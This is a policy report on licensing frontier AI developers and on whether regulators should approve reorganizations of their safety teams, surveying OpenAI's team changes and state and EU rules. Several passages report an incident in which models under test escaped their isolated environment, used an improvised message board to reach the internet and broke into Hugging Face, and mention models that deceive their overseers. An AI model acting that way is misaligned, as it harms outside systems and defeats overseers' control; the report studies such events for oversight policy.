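# Regulatory approval for reorganizing safety teams at licensed AI developers

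## Background: AI licences, safety functions and forms of control

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, members of the US Congress have proposed several plans to license these companies or their products. Broadly, a licensed developer would need the government's permission to train or release its most powerful models, and could lose that permission by breaking the ongoing conditions attached to it. These companies also employ safety teams to keep the models from causing serious harm, and they sometimes reorganize those teams. Should a licensed developer need its regulator's approval before it disbands, merges or shrinks them? Nuclear regulators in the United States and Britain already review some changes of this kind at the sites they license. For AI, such a rule is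 hypothetical because developers are not currently licensed.

### What a licence would involve

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act in September 2023. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists its five parts: licensing, liability for harms, national security, transparency and consumer protection. Companies that develop sophisticated models, or models for high-risk situations, would have to register with an independent oversight body, as the law firm Akin Gump explained in *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). To hold a licence, developers would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of adverse incidents. The oversight body could also audit applicants. *Certified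 Safe* (2024), a detailed design for government approval of frontier AI, quotes these conditions and notes that the idea had support in the industry at the time. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke in favour of licensing requirements before the Senate.

Two years later Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It applies to any system whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer of such a system must take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on request. A developer that refuses may not deploy the system, and each day of violation costs at least $1 million. This is less than a licence, because the developer must take part in the testing but the model doesn't have to meet any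 set standard. The ban also doesn't cover purely internal use, since the bill defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the company. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary must send Congress a plan that recommends, among other things, "licensing requirements".

Proposals differ in what they license, which matters for safety teams. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) distinguishes a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one, and suggests that deployment licences alone may be inadequate where a model could cause large-scale harm. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026 according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service, would license models. Developers would need approval for each advanced model before release, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*. In its *Model Legislation*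 (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a permit system that relies on independent private audits.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes Representative Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, which would license the company itself and borrows from the supervision of national banks. She released the framework in October 2026 but has not yet introduced it as a bill. Congress would have to approve the charter of any AI company worth $1 billion or more, while smaller companies would apply to a new federal authority. Every charter would come up for renewal after ten years, and executives would certify safety and compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury.

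A regulator that reviews models one at a time might deal with the developer mainly at release. If the developer broke up its testing team in March and submitted no new model until October, the regulator could go seven months without a reason to ask about the change. A charter, or a deployment licence that lasts only while the holder maintains its safety standards, creates a continuing relationship, so a duty to report reorganizations or seek approval for them would fit more naturally.

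Some of the other plans in Congress would not require developers to hold a licence. A House discussion draft from June 2026 would have the government license outside auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The SAFE AI Act would combine required safety frameworks and incident reports with an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Anthropic's draft bill is furthest from licensing because the government would need a court order to block a model, whereas under a licence the developer needs permission. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), from the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge, and could do so only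 over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

### Whether any licence is in force

As of December 2026, no federal law in the United States licenses frontier AI developers. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord in September, and there are a growing number of bills and drafts. Lawmakers have no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*.

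The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that AI developers already need a licence in practice, and it cites events from the summer of 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and in July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Yet the president's order of 2 June had disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The think tank is a critic of the administration, but Hashim and colleagues likewise write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize current practice.

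Even if one accepts the label, these episodes concern when a model may be released and who may use it. No public information links permission to release a model to how its developer organizes its safety staff. However, the administration has kept its framework for frontier models secret, so outsiders can't rule out such a link.

No clause on reorganizing safety staff has turned up in any published licensing proposal. The U.S. Senate bill of 2025 covers systems, tests and data, but not how a developer organizes its workforce. Hashim and colleagues mention no such clause in their comparison of the MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER bills, although a news summary could easily omit a minor provision. The closest provision is in Jayapal's framework. Broadband Breakfast reports that under it each company would have an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board, and the board would include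 a technical safety specialist. That would protect one post and one reporting line. A chartered company would presumably breach its charter if it put its chief safety officer under the head of product, but it might not if it kept the officer and dismissed half the staff underneath.

### What safety teams do

Safety work varies by company, but most of it falls under five headings. Capability testing assesses, usually before release, whether a model could do serious damage, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. Alignment research studies how to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend, and how to notice when it doesn't. One failure that worries researchers is what the Senate bill calls "scheming behavior", in which a model deceives the people in charge of it, perhaps by hiding what it can do.

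Safeguards are protections that engineers build around a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests and limits on which computers an AI agent can reach. Monitoring means watching what models do, both inside the company and among customers, and investigating when something goes wrong. An incident in July 2026 showed why monitoring is needed inside the company. An agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the breach began during an internal test of hacking ability, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Testing, safeguards and monitoring depend on each other, because a test of dangerous skills is itself dangerous if nobody contains or watches it.

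The last safety function is to gather the test results and advise executives on whether the model is fit for release, and with what restrictions. In some organizations this role is only advisory, while in others it carries a decision right, meaning formal authority to delay, restrict or stop a training run or a release.

Each of these tasks is a safety function, meaning a task that keeps a developer's AI systems from causing serious harm, whoever performs it. A safety team is a named group of staff to which the company has assigned one or more of these functions. Either can change without the other. Suppose a developer has a team of twenty people who test whether its models can help with biological weapons. It could break up the team, move all twenty into its product groups and have them run the same tests with the same budget, and the function might be unaffected. Or it could move fifteen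 of the twenty to other work without announcing it, while leaving the team formally unchanged, with the same name and page on the company website.

OpenAI's decision to dissolve its Superalignment team in 2024 did not settle what would happen to the team's research. A rule that protected only teams would apply to harmless reshuffles but miss the quiet transfer of fifteen testers to other work. If the rule protected only functions, the regulator would need some way to tell whether a function still worked, which is harder to determine from an organization chart.

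Six kinds of change are at issue:

- Disbanding. The company dissolves a safety team, and its members leave or join other groups.
- Merging. The company joins a safety team to another group, which may be another safety team or the one that builds the product.
- Shrinking. The team stays but has fewer people, whether through layoffs, transfers or vacancies that nobody fills.
- Moving a reporting line. The head of testing used to answer to the chief executive, say, and now answers to the manager who has to ship the model. This can weaken independence, the freedom of safety staff to report problems and object without depending on the managers whose work they check.
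- Removing a decision right. A safety lead who could stop a release now only gives an opinion on it.
- Cutting computing resources. Safety researchers need the same scarce chips as everyone else in the company, to run models and experiments on them. A team with all its people and a quarter of its computing time will do less.

Disbanding a safety team is hard to hide, and staff tend to talk about layoffs. Changing the team's reporting line, taking away its decision rights or reducing its share of chips is less visible because these changes leave job titles and headcount the same.

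### Five forms of control

A government that wanted a say in such changes could use forms of control ranging from very light to very firm. They are listed below in that order, based on how much the change depends on the regulator.

Publication is the lightest form of control. The company makes information available to everyone and needs nobody's agreement, as when a restaurant chain prints calorie counts on its menu. American states have taken this approach to frontier AI in general. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around implementing and publishing safety frameworks, and cites laws and bills in California, New York and Illinois as examples. For safety teams, the developer would publish a description of who does the safety work and update it when the arrangement changes.

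Under notice afterwards, the company makes the change and then tells the regulator within a deadline, much as a driver sends the licensing office a new address after moving house. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security in this way, within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems on offer to third parties. That wording might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a test with a model that OpenAI had not released.

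Under notice with a waiting period, a company tells the regulator about a planned change, waits for a fixed time, and may go ahead unless the regulator intervenes. A rule of this type protects trees in English conservation areas. Anyone who wants to fell one must generally give the council six weeks' notice. The council can use that time to place the tree under a preservation order, and if it does nothing, the owner may fell the tree. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use powerful new models to build their successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. That wait would be notice with a waiting period only if the developer also had to tell a regulator at the start and the regulator could object before the end.

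Halting power lets the regulator stop a change that is already under way until it consents to a restart. A building inspector who finds a dangerous house extension half built, for example, can issue a stop-work order that lasts until the inspector lifts it. The AI Kill Switch Act contains a similar power over AI systems. Under it, Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for a company that defied an emergency order. For a reorganization, the hypothetical equivalent would be an order to stop moving the testers when only half of them had moved. The regulator has to learn of the change in time to stop it, so in practice halting power depends on some form of notice or inspection.

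Prior approval is the firmest form of control because the change must wait until the regulator agrees to it. If the English tree already has a preservation order, waiting six weeks is not enough, and the owner generally needs the council's written consent before touching it. A company can proceed if the regulator hasn't responded by the end of a waiting period, but under prior approval it must keep waiting. The MONITOR Act would apply prior approval to the release of models. Applied to safety teams, prior approval would require a developer to submit its plan for the merger or the cuts and keep the existing arrangement in place until the regulator answered.

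A single rule can apply different forms of control to different kinds of change. For instance, the US nuclear rule on quality assurance programs requires prior approval for changes that reduce a plant operator's commitments, but lets the operator report other changes after making them.

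## How AI developers reorganized their safety teams, 2023 to 2026

Most of the known cases are at OpenAI. Between May 2024 and February 2026 it dissolved three teams that did safety or closely related work, and in July 2026 it placed its remaining safety teams under a research executive. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had dissolved a fourth team, which the company denies. The cases at Microsoft, Meta and xAI are shorter. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaked memos, unnamed sources and people who had just quit, so they know far more about who left than about what happened to the work.

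### The teams OpenAI dissolved

OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, led it with the researcher Jan Leike, and OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the company's computing power. Both leaders left in May 2024. Leike wrote as he left that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reports that after they left, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining members into its broader research. The company described the change as integrating the group more deeply into research.

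OpenAI's Superalignment team did research on future systems, and no published account shows that it had authority over releases, so dissolving it probably didn't remove anyone's veto. Less than ten days after the dissolution, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety decisions. Its first members were Sam Altman, other directors and several senior staff. The committee did no alignment research, so it couldn't replace the team.

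Nobody has published a reliable headcount for Superalignment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, gave Fortune (2024) figures for a wider group. He said that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) remained that August.

The next team OpenAI disbanded was AGI Readiness, whose leader, Miles Brundage, advised the company on how well it and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. He resigned in October 2024 after more than six years, and OpenAI absorbed his team into other departments, according to Obsolete, a newsletter on AI, capitalism and geopolitics. Brundage wrote when he left that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and he cited limits on what he could publish as one of his reasons. The coverage doesn't give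 the size of his team or what explanation the company offered.

A team of advisers is hard for any rule on reorganizations to cover. Unlike testers, who can run the same tests in another department, advisers who are split across several departments no longer give executives a joint view, even though they may stay employed and hold the same opinions. In this case, the senior person who would have delivered that view had also left.

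OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, which was hard to classify, lasted about 16 months. Altman announced it in September 2024, with the researcher Joshua Achiam as its head. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that the team had closed, that its seven employees had moved to other teams in the preceding weeks, and that Achiam would become "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the new assignments to Ropek (2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*) and described the change as routine reorganization.

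Reporters disagreed about what the Mission Alignment team had been for. According to Platformer, its purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity. Ropek quotes a company description about ensuring that AI systems are "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The work in Ropek's description is clearly a safety function, but explaining a mission to staff and the public doesn't keep a model from causing harm. Gizmodo and others have called Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but none of this coverage shows that it took over the earlier team's research. If an approval rule had existed, an official would have had to decide which description was accurate before knowing whether the rule applied.

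### The merger of July 2026

The largest confirmed change came at OpenAI in July 2026. Johannes Heidecke had been head of safety systems since 2024, and his work covered model alignment and evaluations for dangerous capabilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. On 10 July, Maxwell Zeff of Wired reported that Heidecke was leaving after a reorganization. Zeff had seen a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under her.

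In explaining the reorganization, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened, so the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He added in a statement to Wired that safety work should shape decisions about models, products and launches earlier and more directly.

The change combined a merger with a new reporting line. The coverage doesn't identify Heidecke's manager, so it is unclear how far the head of safety systems moved in the hierarchy. Jain sits one level lower than Heidecke did if he reported directly to Chen, but she may have the same rank under a different person if he already reported to a vice president. A "role in shaping" launch decisions could mean anything from attending the meeting to holding a veto, and no report on the merger establishes who could delay a release before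 it or who can do so now.

Critics of the merger argue that a safety team inside research has less independence, and less leverage to delay or block a product, than a team that reports separately. Glaese already ran alignment, which complicates this argument, but she is now responsible for research as well. When a safety evaluation and a training run need the same chips in the same week, she can choose between them without any disagreement reaching the people above her. Gizmodo, which joked about how often OpenAI loses its heads of safety, conceded that it had no direct evidence of a company trimming safety procedures to ship products faster.

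A month later, in mid-August, Wired described the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models as still in the middle of a messy reorganization, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

At the same time, OpenAI was dealing with the Hugging Face incident. Models it was testing had escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them and broken into Hugging Face's systems, mostly between 10 and 13 July. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and disclosed its involvement the next day. Because of the incident, the next report about OpenAI's safety teams drew a lot of attention.

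### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 to assess whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe, such as by aiding cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons, and to develop ways to limit that risk. The team has changed leaders often. OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other research in July 2024 without announcing the change. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in the spring of 2025 to work on healthcare applications, which the public learned from his LinkedIn page some weeks later. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead the team.

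In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's duties among existing teams. Other outlets repeated the story, and some had to correct it within about a day. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, which had published *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety".

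The two accounts share a good deal:

- Scandinaro no longer heads Preparedness. He remains at OpenAI and works on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.
- Different senior people are responsible for different risks, such as biological threats and cyberattacks.
- The work continues in some form. The Next Web adds that nobody appears to have lost a job.

The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree on whether a Preparedness team still exists. The newspaper had not withdrawn its report by 18 August. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) sides with the company. Engadget apologized for the article's first version and now understands that the only change is Scandinaro's removal as head. The number of outlets on either side is weak evidence, because ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) and the others all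 drew on one newspaper report and one company statement. The Next Web admits that it hadn't asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the restructuring would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". His remark also leaves open whether Preparedness was broken up, because it could equally describe the merger under Glaese, which everyone accepts took place.

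In April 2025 a company spokesperson told Obsolete that preparedness work was already spread across several teams, which dealt with capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. If so, the arrangement that the Financial Times described in 2026 was partly a year old, and the quarrel may be over a smaller change than it seems. The main change in July may have been the loss of a person whose whole job was to coordinate the work.

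Judging by the public evidence, the specialists and their tasks probably stayed in place, while the separate post of head of Preparedness was eliminated or became part of Jain's job. Whether the remaining specialists count as a team is partly a matter of definition. The loss of the separate post matters more, because somebody has to notice when moderate results in cyber and in self-improvement add up to a serious one. Jain can do that, but she also runs the rest of safety systems, and in July she was only its interim head.

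The confusion already appears in a public reference source, the monitor of AI incidents and hazards run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor's AI-generated entry, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, records the team as dissolved and leaves out the denial.

### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

In March 2023 Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. The newsletter that later broke the Mission Alignment story reported the layoffs. The team had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020, but a reorganization in October 2022 moved most of them elsewhere and left about seven. Microsoft said it still had an Office of Responsible AI to set policy and had added people to work on responsible AI in its product groups. Former members objected that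 they had been the ones who turned the policy into design changes.

Microsoft first shrank its team by about three quarters, then closed it. Under a rule that applied only to disbanding teams, a regulator would not have reviewed the changes until only seven people were left.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. The Information, a technology news site, reported that most members were moving to the group that builds generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said the members would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. This team and Microsoft's dealt largely with fairness and the effects of ordinary products, so some of their work would fall outside a licence aimed at severe harm.

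There is less evidence about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In February 2026, during a series of departures, a former employee told The Verge that safety was a dead organization there. The claim is serious, but it came without a date, a headcount or an announced decision. xAI may have let its safety staff shrink without reorganizing them.

| Date | Developer and team | Type of change | Stated reason |
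|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Microsoft, ethics and society | Disbanding, after shrinking in 2022 | None specific; said the work continued in a central office and product groups |
| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Disbanding; most staff to generative AI | None specific; said staff would keep supporting responsible AI |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | Disbanding; staff to research | Deeper integration with research |
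| October 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Disbanding; staff to other departments | None reported |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Disbanding; seven staff to other teams | Routine reorganization |
| February 2026 | xAI, safety staff | Possible shrinking, on a former employee's account | None reported |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, all safety teams | Merging with research; new reporting line | Faster training and releases need closer coordination |
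| Late July 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness | Disputed: disbanding, or a change of head only | "Streamlining", in the first reports; OpenAI denies the disbanding |

### Whether the changes weakened safety work

OpenAI reorganizes its safety teams regularly, with four confirmed cases in 26 months, so an approval rule would have applied to the company about twice a year. Leaders left just before or during most of these changes. The company usually reassigned staff, which makes it hard for outsiders to follow what happened to their work.

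The list is also uneven, with five entries for OpenAI and none for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. That may reflect steadier management at those two companies. It may also reflect how many reporters cover OpenAI and how many of its former employees talk to them. If a less closely watched developer reassigned seven people, the change might go unreported.

It is much harder to show that any of these changes made a model more dangerous, and events in August 2026 give reason not to assume it. OpenAI had found that it could not rule out the highest level of concern for the hacking abilities of Astra, a model it had not yet released. It moved parts of the testing into more isolated environments and began to consider tighter limits on who could use the model's strongest capabilities, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. The Preparedness team had been responsible for assessing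 this kind of risk, but OpenAI took these steps after the team's reported breakup, so the company was still assessing dangerous capabilities and acting on the results.

The episode doesn't prove that the new structure works as well as the old one. The restrictions came within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, when caution had unusually strong support. The assessment staff may have been using methods and plans from before the change, which could be outdated for a year before anyone noticed. OpenAI also hasn't said who made the decision.

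The Next Web argues that under the old structure a named team was responsible for decisions about critical risks. But in April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had placed all safety governance under an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, whose chair oversaw judgments about which safeguards a model needed. If that division of labour still held in 2026, the Preparedness team supplied the measurements and the committee judged them. The August decision could then have followed the same process whether or not the team still existed, and a change in the committee's membership or powers might matter more than a change in the team.

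The Hugging Face incident suggests that safety work can also fail when the teams are in place. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realize that the message board existed or why it mattered. They closed some routes and resumed the tests, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. The first warning came more than a month before the press reported the merger, and well before the reported end of Preparedness. Monitoring picked up the danger, but the people who needed the information did not get it, a failure that no approval rule for reorganizations would have caught.

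Some of the most direct evidence of reduced safety work concerns changes to testing, which a company could make without reorganizing its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, a description that the company's spokesperson suggested was unfair. The same month Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped an earlier promise to test versions of its models that had received extra training in risky subjects such as bioengineering. Anyone can check Adler's point by comparing the two versions of the framework.

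Former OpenAI employee David Robinson, who helped draft the framework, wrote in October 2026 that the company was failing to reach the level of care he thought necessary, and OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to (People Matters, *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*). That month, three dismissed safety employees warned the company's oversight bodies that colleagues had become afraid to speak (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). These accounts deserve weight because the former employees saw the work up close, but they concern the climate inside the company and can't show which function, if any, a particular reorganization damaged.

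### What would show a lost function

Showing that a reorganization caused a developer to lose a safety function requires comparing the same work before and after. Suppose a testing team ran 40 tests on each new model over six weeks and delivered the results ten days before the release decision. A year after the team merged with another, its former members run 25 tests in two weeks and deliver the results on the morning of the launch. That would be strong evidence of a loss, unless the company could point to an innocent cause, such as automation that speeds up the tests or a better test that replaces several old ones.

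The right measure depends on the team's function. For alignment research, it might be whether the team's named projects continued, and with how many people and how much computing time. This is the weakest measure, because a project's budget and staffing don't reliably indicate whether it succeeds. For advice on releases, the useful records are those of objections, which can show whether safety staff who recommended a delay reached someone able to order it and whether they received an answer.

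Monitoring is easier to measure because events have dates. According to OpenAI's own timeline, the first unintended internet access occurred on 26 May, and the company began stopping the test runs on 19 July, 54 days later. A single delay can't show a trend, but if a developer recorded the delay for every incident, including minor ones, a reviewer could see whether delays grew after the monitoring staff changed managers.

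Even a clear decline after a reorganization would not prove that the reorganization caused it. Models improve quickly, and a monitoring group of constant size and skill will miss more as the agents it watches become more capable and more numerous. A reviewer would want to compare the reorganized function with one that the company left alone over the same months, or with the same function at another developer. Outsiders can't make that comparison for any case in the table, because any records that would allow it belong to the companies.

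## What existing law and agreements require when a safety team changes

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make developers publish an account of how they organize their safety work, although the detailed records stay inside the companies. The European Union has a code of practice with similar duties. OpenAI has extra obligations to the attorneys general of Delaware and California because it began as a charity. None of these rules lets a government official refuse a change to a safety team. At most, the developer must publish or report the change, and whether it must do so depends largely on what it chose to write down beforehand.

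### California's published framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the model for the other two state laws. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, companies that have trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. The framework describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and no official has to approve it.

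Among other topics, the framework must describe the internal governance practices the developer uses to ensure it carries out its safety processes (DLA Piper, 2025). That wording is broad enough to cover a reporting line or a committee, but a developer could also respond with a paragraph about annual staff training.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper notes that the law doesn't define the term. The developer may also black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. A company could try to use the trade secrets exception to withhold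 its organization chart.

For safety teams, the duty to comply may matter more than the duty to publish. Suppose a framework states that the head of testing reports to the chief executive and can delay a release. If the company moved that person under the head of product without amending the framework, it would violate it. The attorney general could then seek a civil penalty, which is how the state enforces the act, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). But the company can avoid the violation by amending the framework when it makes the move, which requires nobody's agreement, and the public may not learn of the amendment for a month.

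An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required an independent auditor to assess each year, starting in 2030, whether a developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and to send the attorney general a summary. Legislators dropped the audits to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The remaining law mostly requires disclosure. According to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature intended to create more transparency, while collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

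### What OpenAI wrote in its framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53, contains very little about who does safety work. Its section on responsibility assigns compliance to two legal entities, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, and states that both maintain governance structures designed to meet the law. It does not specify reporting lines, team sizes or budgets. The section refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's older and voluntary safety document, for more detail on release decisions.

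The document's rules for updates mention two senior safety posts, the Head of Safety Systems and the Head of Preparedness. Both may propose an update, as may the Safety Advisory Group, the general counsel and several others. OpenAI's legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are needed. Material updates go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the directors of the Irish company "for oversight", and OpenAI commits to publishing them within 30 days.

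OpenAI's July 2026 merger probably didn't make any sentence of the May version false. OpenAI still had a head of safety systems, though an interim one, and the two legal entities had the same duties as before. If OpenAI also abolished the separate post of head of Preparedness, the list of people who may propose updates would include a job that no longer existed. The company's lawyers could reasonably call that immaterial, since everyone else on the list could still propose updates. SB 53 may therefore not have required OpenAI to publish anything about the merger.

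Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, calls the new framework a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The older document makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The newer one mentions the group's recommendations but doesn't assign it those decisions. OpenAI (2026) replies in effect that the two documents serve different purposes, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. That description is fair, but it supports the critics' objection, because SB 53 penalties apply to the framework a company publishes under that law. A company can therefore keep its more specific promises in another document and change them at less legal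 risk. OpenAI's cross-reference to the appendix might bring some of those promises back under SB 53, but a court would have to decide that.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Polk's summary, large developers must publish a framework, review it every year and republish it with a justification after a material change. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements. A developer whose website still described a separate testing team six months after dissolving it might violate that ban. Penalties are modest, with limits of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Before the final amendment, the state's attorney general could have sought $10 million and $30 million. A first violation would now cost the smallest company covered at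 most 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

New York might eventually be able to regulate changes to safety teams through rulemaking. The RAISE Act gives rulemaking authority to a new state office, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If that authority extends far enough, the office could define a material change to include, for example, a testing team losing its separate reporting line. That would be quicker than passing a new statute.

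Illinois enacted SB 315 in the summer of 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a developer's framework must cover how the developer makes sure staff follow it, and that the developer has 30 days to publish and justify a material modification. The official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists internal governance among the required topics.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits are annual and start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must be competent and free of conflicts of interest. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the audit tests compliance with the act's framework requirements. A summary from Carahsoft, a technology vendor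 and so a less reliable source than the law firms, adds that the developer must publish the results within 30 days and send them to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

Unlike someone reading a developer's website, an auditor can ask who runs the dangerous-capability tests now and who ran them last year. The auditor would have a clear finding if the testing team was inside the research division and the framework had promised to keep it outside, but little basis for objecting to either arrangement if the framework had promised only "appropriate governance structures". A developer could also merge its teams in February 2027 and not face its first audit until 2028, by which time some of the people who knew the old arrangement may have left.

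### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the developers of the most capable models and goes into more organizational detail than the American state laws do. A signatory commits to defining who is responsible for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking serious risks at each level of the company. Its senior management must also ensure that these people have suitable resources, including staff, money and computing power. This commitment matters because outsiders rarely see a cut in computing time.

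A signatory must describe this division of responsibility in its safety framework and keep the framework up to date. It must send the full text to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and send any update within five business days of confirming it. SB 53, by contrast, requires only publication. The chapter doesn't require the company to wait for the AI Office's agreement before moving staff.

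OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is also the public summary of its EU framework. It makes the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for overseeing risk for EU purposes and commits OpenAI to writing a plan to correct any failure to follow the Code. The AI Office may receive a much fuller version, possibly including the reporting lines that the public version lacks. If so, a European official might have learned of the July merger from an updated framework, while Californians had to learn of it from the press. No public information shows whether that happened.

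### The attorneys general's conditions on OpenAI

The obligations that come closest to covering a safety team are in two agreements that apply only to OpenAI. Both agreements rest on charity law. OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware nonprofit, and Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Both officials therefore had grounds to review OpenAI's 2024 proposal to free its business from the nonprofit's oversight.

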